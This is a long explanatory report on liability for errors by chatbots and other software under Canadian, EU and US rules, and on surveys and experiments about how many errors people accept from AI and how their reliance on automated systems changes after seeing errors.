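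Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In its 2024 decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, described this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

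The tribunal also held that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from an ordinary web page or a chatbot. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT, so it may well have been conventional software with prepared replies. In this case, at least, the same standard applied to both kinds of product. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a practical warning for any company that replaces a help page with an assistant.

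The Hamm ruling also concerns an operator's own chatbot. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes a beauty clinic sued over statements by its website's chatbot. The clinic's managing directors, who call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors but not recognised specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A clinic knows its own doctors' qualifications, just as an airline knows its own refund policy, so it can check such answers far more easily than a patient or Google could.

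### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Munich judges found that the EU's AI Act did not affect the publishers' claim. To the extent that the Act already applied, it let people complain to a regulator but did not replace their rights under national law.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions. The Act sets no percentage, so developers must justify what is appropriate for the system's purpose. Under the Act, the European Commission should encourage better ways of measuring accuracy.

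Article 15 does not cover most everyday uses of a general assistant. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. A person who asks a chatbot for a train time gets no protection from Article 15, but a company that builds the same model into a recruitment tool would have to comply. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

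Buyers will need to read a developer's stated accuracy carefully. As with predicted arrival times, the figure can depend on how large an error must be to count, and a developer who sets the measure can choose one that makes the system look better. The stated figure is still useful because a customer or regulator can test the system against it.

### Product liability for software

The EU's new product liability directive applies to both conventional software and AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Judges can presume some of what the person must show when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

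Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A judge would therefore consider the product's purpose, how the manufacturer presented it and how people could be expected to use it, rather than compare its error rate with a fixed limit. Manufacturers cannot escape liability through their contract terms. The directive's explanatory text adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

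The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not damaged reputations, and companies cannot claim under it. It would not have helped the Munich publishers or Moffatt, who lost only money.

It is unclear how far the EU's new product liability directive covers bad advice. Its explanatory text states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021 under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

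A provider whose chatbot suggested the same treatment could argue that this, too, was only information. The injured user could reply that software wrote the advice and software now counts as a product. Both arguments are reasonable, and the directive does not clearly settle which should prevail. A map in a car may be easier to classify, because the explanatory text lists the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can count as part of a product.

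### The FTC's inquiry

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, instead enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry does not mean that either company has broken the law.

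An agency that polices deception mainly checks whether a product performs as well as its maker claims. In 2025, for example, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. If Workado had advertised the lower figure, customers might have thought the tool useless, but they would have had little reason to feel deceived. This approach gives companies an incentive to admit errors but doesn't require them to make fewer.

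None of these three measures sets a numerical limit on error rates for general assistants. Such limits do apply to some conventional software, for example in American traffic information services and industrial safety systems. These rules cover narrow tasks in which an inspector can establish the right answer. A regulator could set a similar limit for an assistant that only reads out bus times, but for one that answers any question, it would first have to decide which questions to count.

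### Who should have to check

Those who think liability should follow authorship have the better argument when the error harms someone other than the user. The publishers never agreed to Google's terms and could not protect themselves by reading more carefully. A warning helped OpenAI in the Walters case because the only reader concerned did not believe the answer. A provider that shows an accusation to thousands of people cannot assume they will all be as careful as a journalist with access to the documents.

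A general warning does not help users find the wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer. The question mark that European cars show beside a speed limit is more useful, since it appears only when the displayed limit is a guess. Providers would have a stronger case for shifting the duty to check onto users if their warnings singled out doubtful answers in this way, and if users could check those answers with reasonable effort.

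Liability can also make a useful product worse. TCI Law observes that Google could avoid most such lawsuits by programming its AI never to say anything negative about a company or a person, but then someone who asked whether an email was a fraud would get no help. Suppose a feature saves 100 users €500 each and wrongly accuses two honest firms, which lose €5,000 each. If the provider earns €2,000 from the feature and has to compensate both firms, it will lose €8,000 and probably withdraw the feature, even though users gain five times as much as the firms lose. If the provider never has to compensate anyone, it has no financial reason to spend €1,000 on a check that would prevent one of the false accusations.

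The rule that the Munich judges left open would avoid some of this. A provider would have to investigate a specific complaint properly and stop repeating a claim that proved false, but would not have to guarantee every answer in advance. Under that rule, Google would have lost in both Munich and Aachen, and OpenAI would still have won against Walters, who never asked for a correction. The rule would also cover errors like the missing bridge at Snow Creek, which a resident had allegedly reported to Google. There is little reason to wait for a complaint when a company already knows the right answer, as Air Canada did.

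A complaint-based rule protects only people who find out about the error. The doctor in Aachen learned of his supposed conviction because a colleague happened to tell him. Pfitzer advises people in that position to take screenshots with the search words, date and time, because the next search may give a different answer. A firm could therefore lose customers because of an accusation it never sees and could not reproduce in court.

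## Surveys of how many errors people say they would accept

Several surveys have asked people how often a machine may be wrong. Most people set a limit well below the error rates of existing systems, and in medicine they usually want the machine to make fewer errors than the professionals who do the job now. Few of these surveys ask about chatbots. Nearly all concern classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into groups such as "emergency" and "not an emergency".

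### Better than the nurse

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in spring 2025. It covered three tasks: assessing patients with chest pain, assessing patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents read how well people perform it now, then gave the largest number of cases that an AI could miss or refer unnecessarily. Their answers for chest pain were:

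| | Missed, of 100 emergencies | Referred unnecessarily, of 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 66 |
| AI acceptable to physicians | 5 | 50 |
| AI acceptable to the public | 0 | 50 |

The public's limit of zero is presumably the median answer, because one person who allowed a single miss would raise the average above zero. Both groups also demanded better-than-human accuracy on the other two tasks.

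A system can miss fewer emergencies simply by referring more patients. Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, but would then be useless. His respondents wanted both fewer missed emergencies and fewer unnecessary referrals. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain and 100 of them are emergencies. The nurse would refer 678 people (84 emergencies and 594 others) and miss the other 16 emergencies. An AI that only just met the physicians' limits would refer 545 and miss 5, while one that only just met the public's would refer 550 and miss none. A more cautious nurse could not achieve either result, because both require telling emergencies from other cases more accurately.

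No test could confirm that an AI misses nothing, because by the rule of three, a small error rate is still possible even after a long run without a miss.

About 45% of the physicians surveyed (roughly 225 people) and 31% of the members of the public surveyed (roughly 155) replied. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital also set a stricter limit for AI than for people. The hospital had begun using a program to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, and a local expert judged that it had got the first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll that followed, taken at a morning meeting in February 2022 among staff including radiologists, radiographers and secretaries. The researchers asked how often human readers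 may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, then asked the same about AI models. The 44 people who answered gave averages of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person's answers as an outlier. That person would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including those answers would raise the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

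In an earlier test against experts, the same program had been wrong in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. The program's error rate was therefore almost twice what the staff would accept from AI, while the human readers' similar rate was close to what the staff would accept from humans. But this was an informal poll in one department, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The program's recent mistake may also have influenced the answers, since experiments have found that people often turn against an algorithm after seeing it err. The staff's answers for AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, which was larger than the average answer.

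In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) asked 122 dermatologists in Australia how accurate AI should be compared with their colleagues, rather than asking for a percentage. 52% wanted an AI that helps dermatologists diagnose to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but only 38% set the same standard for an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma.

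In an earlier survey, with answers from 2019, the first figure was 63%. Dermatologists may have become less demanding, but only 16% of those invited to the later survey completed it, so the change may instead reflect differences between the two groups of respondents.

### Similar limits for algorithms and experts

People do not always hold machines to a stricter standard. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports face-to-face interviews with a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers first asked about the credit agency Schufa. Respondents imagined 100 insolvent people, estimated how many Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, and then gave the largest number of such mistakes they would accept. Another pair of questions covered solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent.

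The interviewers then asked similar questions about three other tasks: choosing suitable job applicants, predicting which offenders would commit another crime, and judging whether people with health insurance lived healthily. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, answered questions about computer programs, and the other half about human experts.

People estimated that algorithms make errors about 20% to 30% of the time but would accept only 5% to 7%. The gap was 14 percentage points for credit scoring and 16 to 21 points for the other tasks. Their limits for human experts were also low and did not differ consistently from their limits for algorithms. People aged over 29 accepted about one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

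The surveys' designs may partly explain the difference from Copenhagen. The radiology staff answered both questions in a row, which could have prompted them to distinguish between people and machines. Each German respondent answered about only one of the two, so any difference had to appear between groups who had not compared them.

Many respondents would have rejected systems even though they overestimated how accurate those systems were. Rebitschek and colleagues could check respondents' estimates for two systems. Accuracy here is the chance that a system rates a random person who goes on to default or reoffend as riskier than a random person who does not, so guessing would score 50%. Schufa reports 81% for its credit score, and independent research found 68% for COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. About 46% of respondents overestimated Schufa's accuracy, and 61% overestimated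 that of COMPAS.

A low limit can also be less strict than it sounds. About 21 of every 1,000 people in Germany default on credit within a year. At the average limits respondents gave, a system would catch 20 of them but also wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who pay, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. Rebitschek and colleagues also calculated this share separately for each respondent, and found that an average of 63% of flags would have to be right. Few respondents can have done this arithmetic in an interview, so some may have named limits whose results they would dislike.

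Respondents to a British survey cared even less whether a person or a machine made the decision. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of an eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of having their retinal scans assessed. Each option combined a human or AI reader, an error rate of 5%, 10% or 20%, a waiting time, and either no second check or one by a human or an AI. Clinton and colleagues used the rankings of the 181 people who finished to calculate how much each feature added to an option's appeal.

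| Change | Average gain in appeal |
|---|---|
| Human first reader instead of AI | 0.02 |
| Result in one day instead of four | 0.49 |
| Error rate of 5% instead of 20% | 1.79 |
| Second check by AI instead of none | 2.39 |
| Second check by a human instead of none | 2.55 |

On average, these people valued a second check more than cutting the error rate by three-quarters. They may have assumed that the checker would catch most errors. The tiny figure for a human first reader could be the average of strong preferences in opposite directions, and some people commented that humans should make decisions about humans. Of the 374 people who started the survey, 193 did not finish, and some of those who commented found the ranking too difficult.

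### How the question shapes the answer

People who are asked directly how many errors they would accept can demand perfection without giving anything up. Respondents to the Swedish survey did not have to choose between an AI that misses fewer emergencies and a shorter wait for a doctor. The eye patients had to make trade-offs, because the option with the lowest error rate might have come with no second check.

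Showing people the current human error rate probably also affects how many errors they accept. The Swedish respondents accepted 50 unnecessary referrals per 100 patients from an AI, while the German respondents accepted only 5 to 7 errors per 100 for their tasks. The tasks differ, but 50 may look reasonable to someone who has just read that a nurse makes 66. The German respondents had only their own estimates, and those who expected more errors also tended to accept more. None of these surveys tested the effect by showing the human figure to some respondents and withholding it from others.

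Some surveys measure how important people consider accuracy, not how many errors they would accept. In September 2024, Besanson and Todeschini surveyed 300 people in four English-speaking countries through an online panel. Their main comparison used the 170 who had answered two questions about how important it was that AI-powered tools give accurate information or outputs, one about work and one about private life. For work, 67% chose "very important" or "extremely important", compared with 33% for private life. Someone who considers accuracy extremely important might still accept one error in twenty, so these answers cannot be converted into an error rate. The survey also did not define "accuracy", and some respondents may have taken it to mean no errors at all.

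In the paper, the share choosing "extremely important" was 24.1% for work and 8.8% for private life, a gap of 15.3 points. The abstract gives this gap a z-score (a measure of how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance) of 6.29, but that is the score for the 34-point gap between 67% and 33%. The correct score is 3.80, which is still large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the conclusion stands. There is another discrepancy in the appendix, which reports that about 14% of people left each question blank. In that case, at least 215 of the 300 must have answered both, not 170.

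A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of error people have in mind. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants read about a chatbot that made a plain factual error, invented something or gave a biased answer. They rated the three as about equally serious, but were more willing to use the chatbot again after the factual error than after either of the others.

### Who bears the harm

How many errors people say they would accept depends partly on how those errors would affect them. In Germany, people who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let an algorithm pass an unsuitable job applicant, an error that could work in their favour. Older people were less willing to let it overlook a suitable one.

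Self-interest does not fully explain respondents' answers about credit scoring. They accepted more errors that harmed reliable payers than errors that let defaulters through, although about 98% of people in Germany are reliable payers. Rebitschek and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that people might fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves.

Swedish physicians and the public disagreed about missed emergencies but set the same limit on unnecessary referrals. Physicians see the burden of needless tests, while a patient may think mainly of being the one whose heart attack goes unnoticed. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024), women interviewed in Stockholm similarly preferred to come back for extra scans rather than risk a missed cancer, even after hearing that this would alarm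 more healthy women.

The gap between work and private life may have the same cause. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that errors at work can damage a person's reputation or cost money, while errors in private life are often minor or easy to reverse. But "private life" includes questions about medicine and savings as well as recipes, and their survey did not separate these.

### Why people expect more of machines

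The Stockholm interviews suggest some reasons. The 16 women were attending a hospital where an AI was already reading mammograms alongside radiologists as part of a trial. All of them considered a missed cancer devastating, but they were much more forgiving if a radiologist had missed it, because people make mistakes. Most thought healthcare technology should not make mistakes, but a few said that neither humans nor AI could be right all the time.

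Two of the 16 were concerned that an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic. A radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, but a program can make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Once somebody discovers a systematic error, however, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with radiologists.

Several heart patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said they would be more understanding of a doctor's error than a machine's. Lenskjold et al. suggest that human colleagues build up goodwill, which a program lacks. They add that approved medical programs usually cannot learn from their mistakes, so a program that misreads an X-ray will misread it the same way again. These may be good reasons to forgive the doctor, but they do not make a missed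 cancer any less dangerous to the patient.

People can set stricter error limits for machines than for humans without believing that machines make more mistakes. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, respondents were asked whether AI or doctors would make fewer errors; 36% leaned towards AI, 29% leaned towards doctors and 35% were undecided.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found that opinions on the minimum accuracy varied and that some people thought AI should work "flawlessly". Researchers were more suspicious of very high accuracy. One said a really good result left them "filled with doom", perhaps because it can be a sign of a faulty test.

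Requiring machines to outperform people can do harm if it keeps out a helpful tool. An AI that caught 90 of 100 emergencies and referred no more healthy patients than the nurse would fail both Swedish groups' limits, even though it would miss six fewer emergencies than she does. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even modest accuracy could be valuable if it eased doctors' workload or gave more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues likewise conclude that AI should not necessarily be held to a lower error rate than people, provided that it meets reasonable standards and supports departments that are short of staff.

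### What people say and what they do

The surveys of acceptable error rates record only what economists call stated preferences, which people report, and not revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Some people seem to put up with far more errors in the tools they use than they say they would accept.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who use AI "scribes", generative assistants that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Of these, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, and they still used the tools.

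A 20% error rate for a scribe's notes is not directly comparable with the 6.8% that the Copenhagen staff allowed for AI. A note contains many statements and counts as having an error if any one of them is wrong, while an X-ray program gives a single diagnosis. Many of the doctors also correct the notes, and 41% correct nearly all of them, so their tolerance of errors in a draft does not mean that they would accept the same errors in a patient's record. The survey also covered only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on scribes because of their errors.

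Members of the public also use assistants that they expect to make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 63% used it at least rarely. Using it had no clear effect on how often people thought it was wrong. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its results, about three-quarters said they did so at least sometimes. Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes such tools.

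Respondents who did not check AI's answers gave different reasons, and only some of these amount to tolerating errors. Some used AI for entertainment or for tasks too unimportant to be worth checking. Others thought checking would use up the time the tool was meant to save. But some trusted the answers because the AI "has access to the entire internet", as one person put it. That person may underestimate the error rate rather than accept a high one. Other respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong. Because they lacked that information, their use of AI is only weak evidence of the error rate they would tolerate.

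People can also keep to strict limits on errors by choosing what to use an assistant for. Just over seven in ten of the Swedish physicians had tried chat-based AI, but few used it for clinical decisions. This is consistent with their answers, although workplace rules or concerns about patient privacy could also explain it.

Besanson and Todeschini found that people can depend more on tools in the part of life where they demand less accuracy from them. About 34% of respondents said that losing AI apps would significantly affect their private lives, compared with 15% for work. The question about private life gave navigation as an example of an AI app, so some of this dependence may be on maps rather than chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate stated from revealed preferences, because they did not observe people's behaviour. The surveys of doctors and the public also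 rely on self-reported behaviour.

### Maps and search engines beside chatbots

No survey seems to have asked the same people what error rates they would accept from a chatbot and from conventional software, such as a map or a search engine. The medical surveys compare machines with people, so they cannot show whether the public forgives mistakes in a chatbot that it would not forgive in conventional software.

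A few surveys compare the two kinds of product on questions other than tolerated errors. In a YouGov survey about blame, 74% of US respondents held companies responsible for errors by their AI chatbots, compared with 76% for customer-service mistakes and 79% for wrong information on their websites. Americans therefore seem to make little or no allowance for chatbots when assigning blame.

In a 2026 Pew Research Center poll reported by Healthcare Dive, 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, compared with nearly half of those who used major health websites and 65% of those who got information from health providers. Each group rated a source it had used, so many people evidently use chatbots for health information without considering them highly accurate. They may value the speed or convenience, or have no easy way to reach a doctor.

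In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025. More than half used AI to search the web, and about a third thought it already mattered more to them than standard searching, according to Laughlin, a researcher there. About half of the users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Swedish physicians had only moderate trust in chat-based tools, about the same as in the AI systems that often interpret ECGs.

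A direct comparison would need to keep the task the same. Researchers could ask people how often they would accept a wrong pharmacy closing time from a map app and from a chatbot, first if they were buying shampoo and then if they needed medicine that night. They could tell half of the respondents how often each product is wrong now, and let some choose between a more accurate answer and a faster one.

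## Experiments on how people adjust their trust to errors

In experiments, people rely less on an assistant once they know it has been wrong. But they often don't notice errors on their own, and then they follow a bad assistant about as readily as a good one. When errors are rare, people get few chances to see a system fail and may stop watching for failures.

Unlike survey researchers, experimenters can control how often a system is wrong and observe whether people still rely on it.

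### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. One asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. In the first two experiments, each person then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the third, about half the participants did the same, while the rest saw only a one-line hint for each question.

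The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants agreed with it at the end of the fifth conversation.

| Participants | Assistant right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
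|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Feedback means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The unsure participants discussed a question they had felt very uncertain about, and the assistant was right about half the time. The confident participants had answered correctly and were 95% sure on average, so anyone who agreed with the assistant gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

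With feedback, an assistant with a bad record lost much of its influence. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The bad assistant led 48% to 38%, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

Feedback also had a drawback, because seeing a good record seems to have made people more likely to accept the assistant's next error. Among confident participants, 67% of those who had seen that the assistant was right four times then followed it into an error, compared with 38% of those who had four conversations with an equally accurate assistant but saw no results. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

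Many people also made poor use of the feedback they got. If a question has two possible answers and an assistant is always wrong, the right answer is the one it doesn't give. Anyone who concluded after four errors that the assistant was always wrong would have kept their own answer in the fifth conversation, yet 61% of the unsure participants changed theirs. On average, people in this group rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

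Without feedback, participants still noticed some errors. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, 53% accepted its false claims and 83% accepted its true ones. But those who had heard only false claims were just as likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

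The fourth experiment compared an AI assistant with human advisors, who were other participants with the same instructions. People agreed with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's. Trust in the assistants mostly began high and fell when people saw errors.

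These results probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary mistake would be. The researchers had told the assistant to argue as effectively as possible, even for false answers, whereas a normal assistant might back down when a user objects. Participants had no financial reason to be right, and most were students at one American university. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it.

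None of these assistants was designed to make errors as rarely as a good chatbot does. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that a person will see no errors in five conversations. Even if people were told about every error, they would need to ask about 34 questions to have a 50% chance of seeing one. Experiments with five conversations therefore cannot show how people adjust to an assistant this accurate.

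### Supervising automation that rarely changes

The main evidence on how people supervise a mostly reliable system predates generative assistants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the automation missed.

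The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught far fewer of the automation's failures than people whose automation varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, this difference disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, used ten-minute periods that each contained 16 faults. Automation with a constant error rate missed either 2 of them (12.5%) or 7 (43.75%), and people supervising the better version did not do significantly worse than those supervising the poorer one. They were apparently less attentive because the error rate never changed, rather than because errors were rare, though the groups were too small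 to rule out a moderate effect of rarity.

The researchers draw on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment" to explain this. People form an opinion of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers turned the automation off. People who had supervised steady automation became better at catching faults but remained worse at it than the others.

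### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Rarity alone makes people miss more targets in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Rarity affects experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session.

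People may miss rare targets partly because of inattention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time. Searchers can also get used to answering "nothing there" too quickly, and may catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer.

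*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study of one possible remedy, notes that many earlier studies found the effect hard to reduce. It also cites evidence of the effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in missed lesions when they were rarer, possibly because the task was easy.

### Whether more errors get through

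If people overlook a larger share of errors as a system improves, the improvement could in principle be useless. The number that get through depends on both rates:

Missed errors = error rate × share of errors missed

In the flight simulation, people with steady automation caught roughly the same share of the faults it left them, whether it left 2 or 7 out of 16, so the number they missed fell roughly in proportion to the number left. For visual search, the calculation can also include the rise in the share missed.

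The table also includes figures from a game in which players searched luggage for illegal items, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The table uses these two cutoffs as the frequencies.

| Search | How often the target appeared | Share missed | Missed targets per 10,000 searches |
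|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 350 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Luggage game | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| Luggage game | 0.15% | 73% | 11 |

In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and total misses fell by a factor of about 12. Improvement still reduced misses, but by much less than the error rate alone would suggest. In the luggage game, total misses rose slightly. If players still missed 73% of even rarer items, total misses would fall again, to about 4 per 10,000 at a frequency of 0.05%.

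A large enough drop in the error rate always reduces the total number of errors a person misses, because nobody can miss more than 100% of them. For someone who misses 8% of errors, total misses must fall if errors become more than 12.5 times rarer, but may not fall if the improvement is smaller.

The luggage figures are for individual kinds of item, so players could have been finding other illegal items regularly while overlooking the rarest ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs make a similar distinction for mammograms, where about 0.5% of cases have cancer but one particular sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. Someone checking an assistant's work could likewise become good at spotting wrong dates and still overlook an invented court case.

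Companies can also overestimate how much protection a human checker provides. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on a set of documents, half of which contain an error, and they miss 7% of the errors. If its assistant makes an error in 1% of real documents, the company might expect the reviewers to miss 7 errors per 10,000 documents. If they behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 30.

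These figures all come from older automation or from searches without automation, so they may not transfer to assistants. An assistant's errors could be harder to catch, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, whereas anyone who looks carefully can see a gauge out of range or a gun in a bag. But someone reading a chatbot's answer is often doing nothing else, and people in the flight simulation supervised the automation well when it was their only task. The figures apply most closely to someone who skims an assistant's drafts while doing other work.

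### When people turn against an algorithm

People can also react too strongly to errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion". Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, describes it as people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even after seeing it outperform humans. People who abandon a better algorithm for a human forecaster will make more mistakes.

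People's reaction to an AI's error depends on how large the error is. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster for a statistical prediction. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants avoided the AI when its error was larger than they expected a human's to be, but not merely because it did worse than they had expected. They behaved as if the AI only had to match the human forecaster, a more lenient standard than many survey respondents set.

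Later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest that people dislike the first bit of error most. Going from a perfect forecast to one off by 2 feels worse than going from an error of 10 to 12. This can make people prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one.

For example, suppose an error feels as bad as the square root of its size. A forecaster who is always off by 5 causes an average displeasure of √5, or about 2.24. One who is exactly right half of the time and off by 10 the other half has the same average error but causes an average displeasure of √10 ÷ 2, or about 1.58. People who feel this way will prefer the second forecaster, despite the larger mistakes.

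Dietvorst and Bharti offer this as a reason why people choose human forecasters, who might get a prediction exactly right. It could also favour chatbots, which often give exactly the right answer and occasionally a very wrong one. But the experiments used forecasts, and a slightly wrong forecast can still be useful, while a wrong name or date usually isn't.

In a study of a generative tool, people reacted much more mildly to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Anyone whose bid was high enough paid a randomly drawn price instead of their bid, which gave participants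 a reason to bid honestly.

A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 on average in this game. The table compares that value with the average bids.

| Failures seen | Expected reward at that error rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents when the expected reward fell by 20 cents. They might have valued the best tool at less than $0.45 because they had to write their own instructions for it and might write them badly. Caution about losing money could also have lowered their bids. No participant saw a tool without errors, so the experiment could not measure how much the first error reduced use.

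Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same is true of chatbots, people may not lose much trust when one fails at something easy, even though such a failure can show that its abilities are very different from a person's. The researchers caution that much of what is known about reliance comes from studies of conventional tools that gave simple recommendations, and that it is unclear how far those results apply to generative AI.

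### How explanations and tone affect reliance

An assistant usually explains its answer, and people might use the explanation to judge whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested this by asking people how likely a model's answers were to be correct, then comparing these estimates, and the model's own confidence, with how often the model was right.

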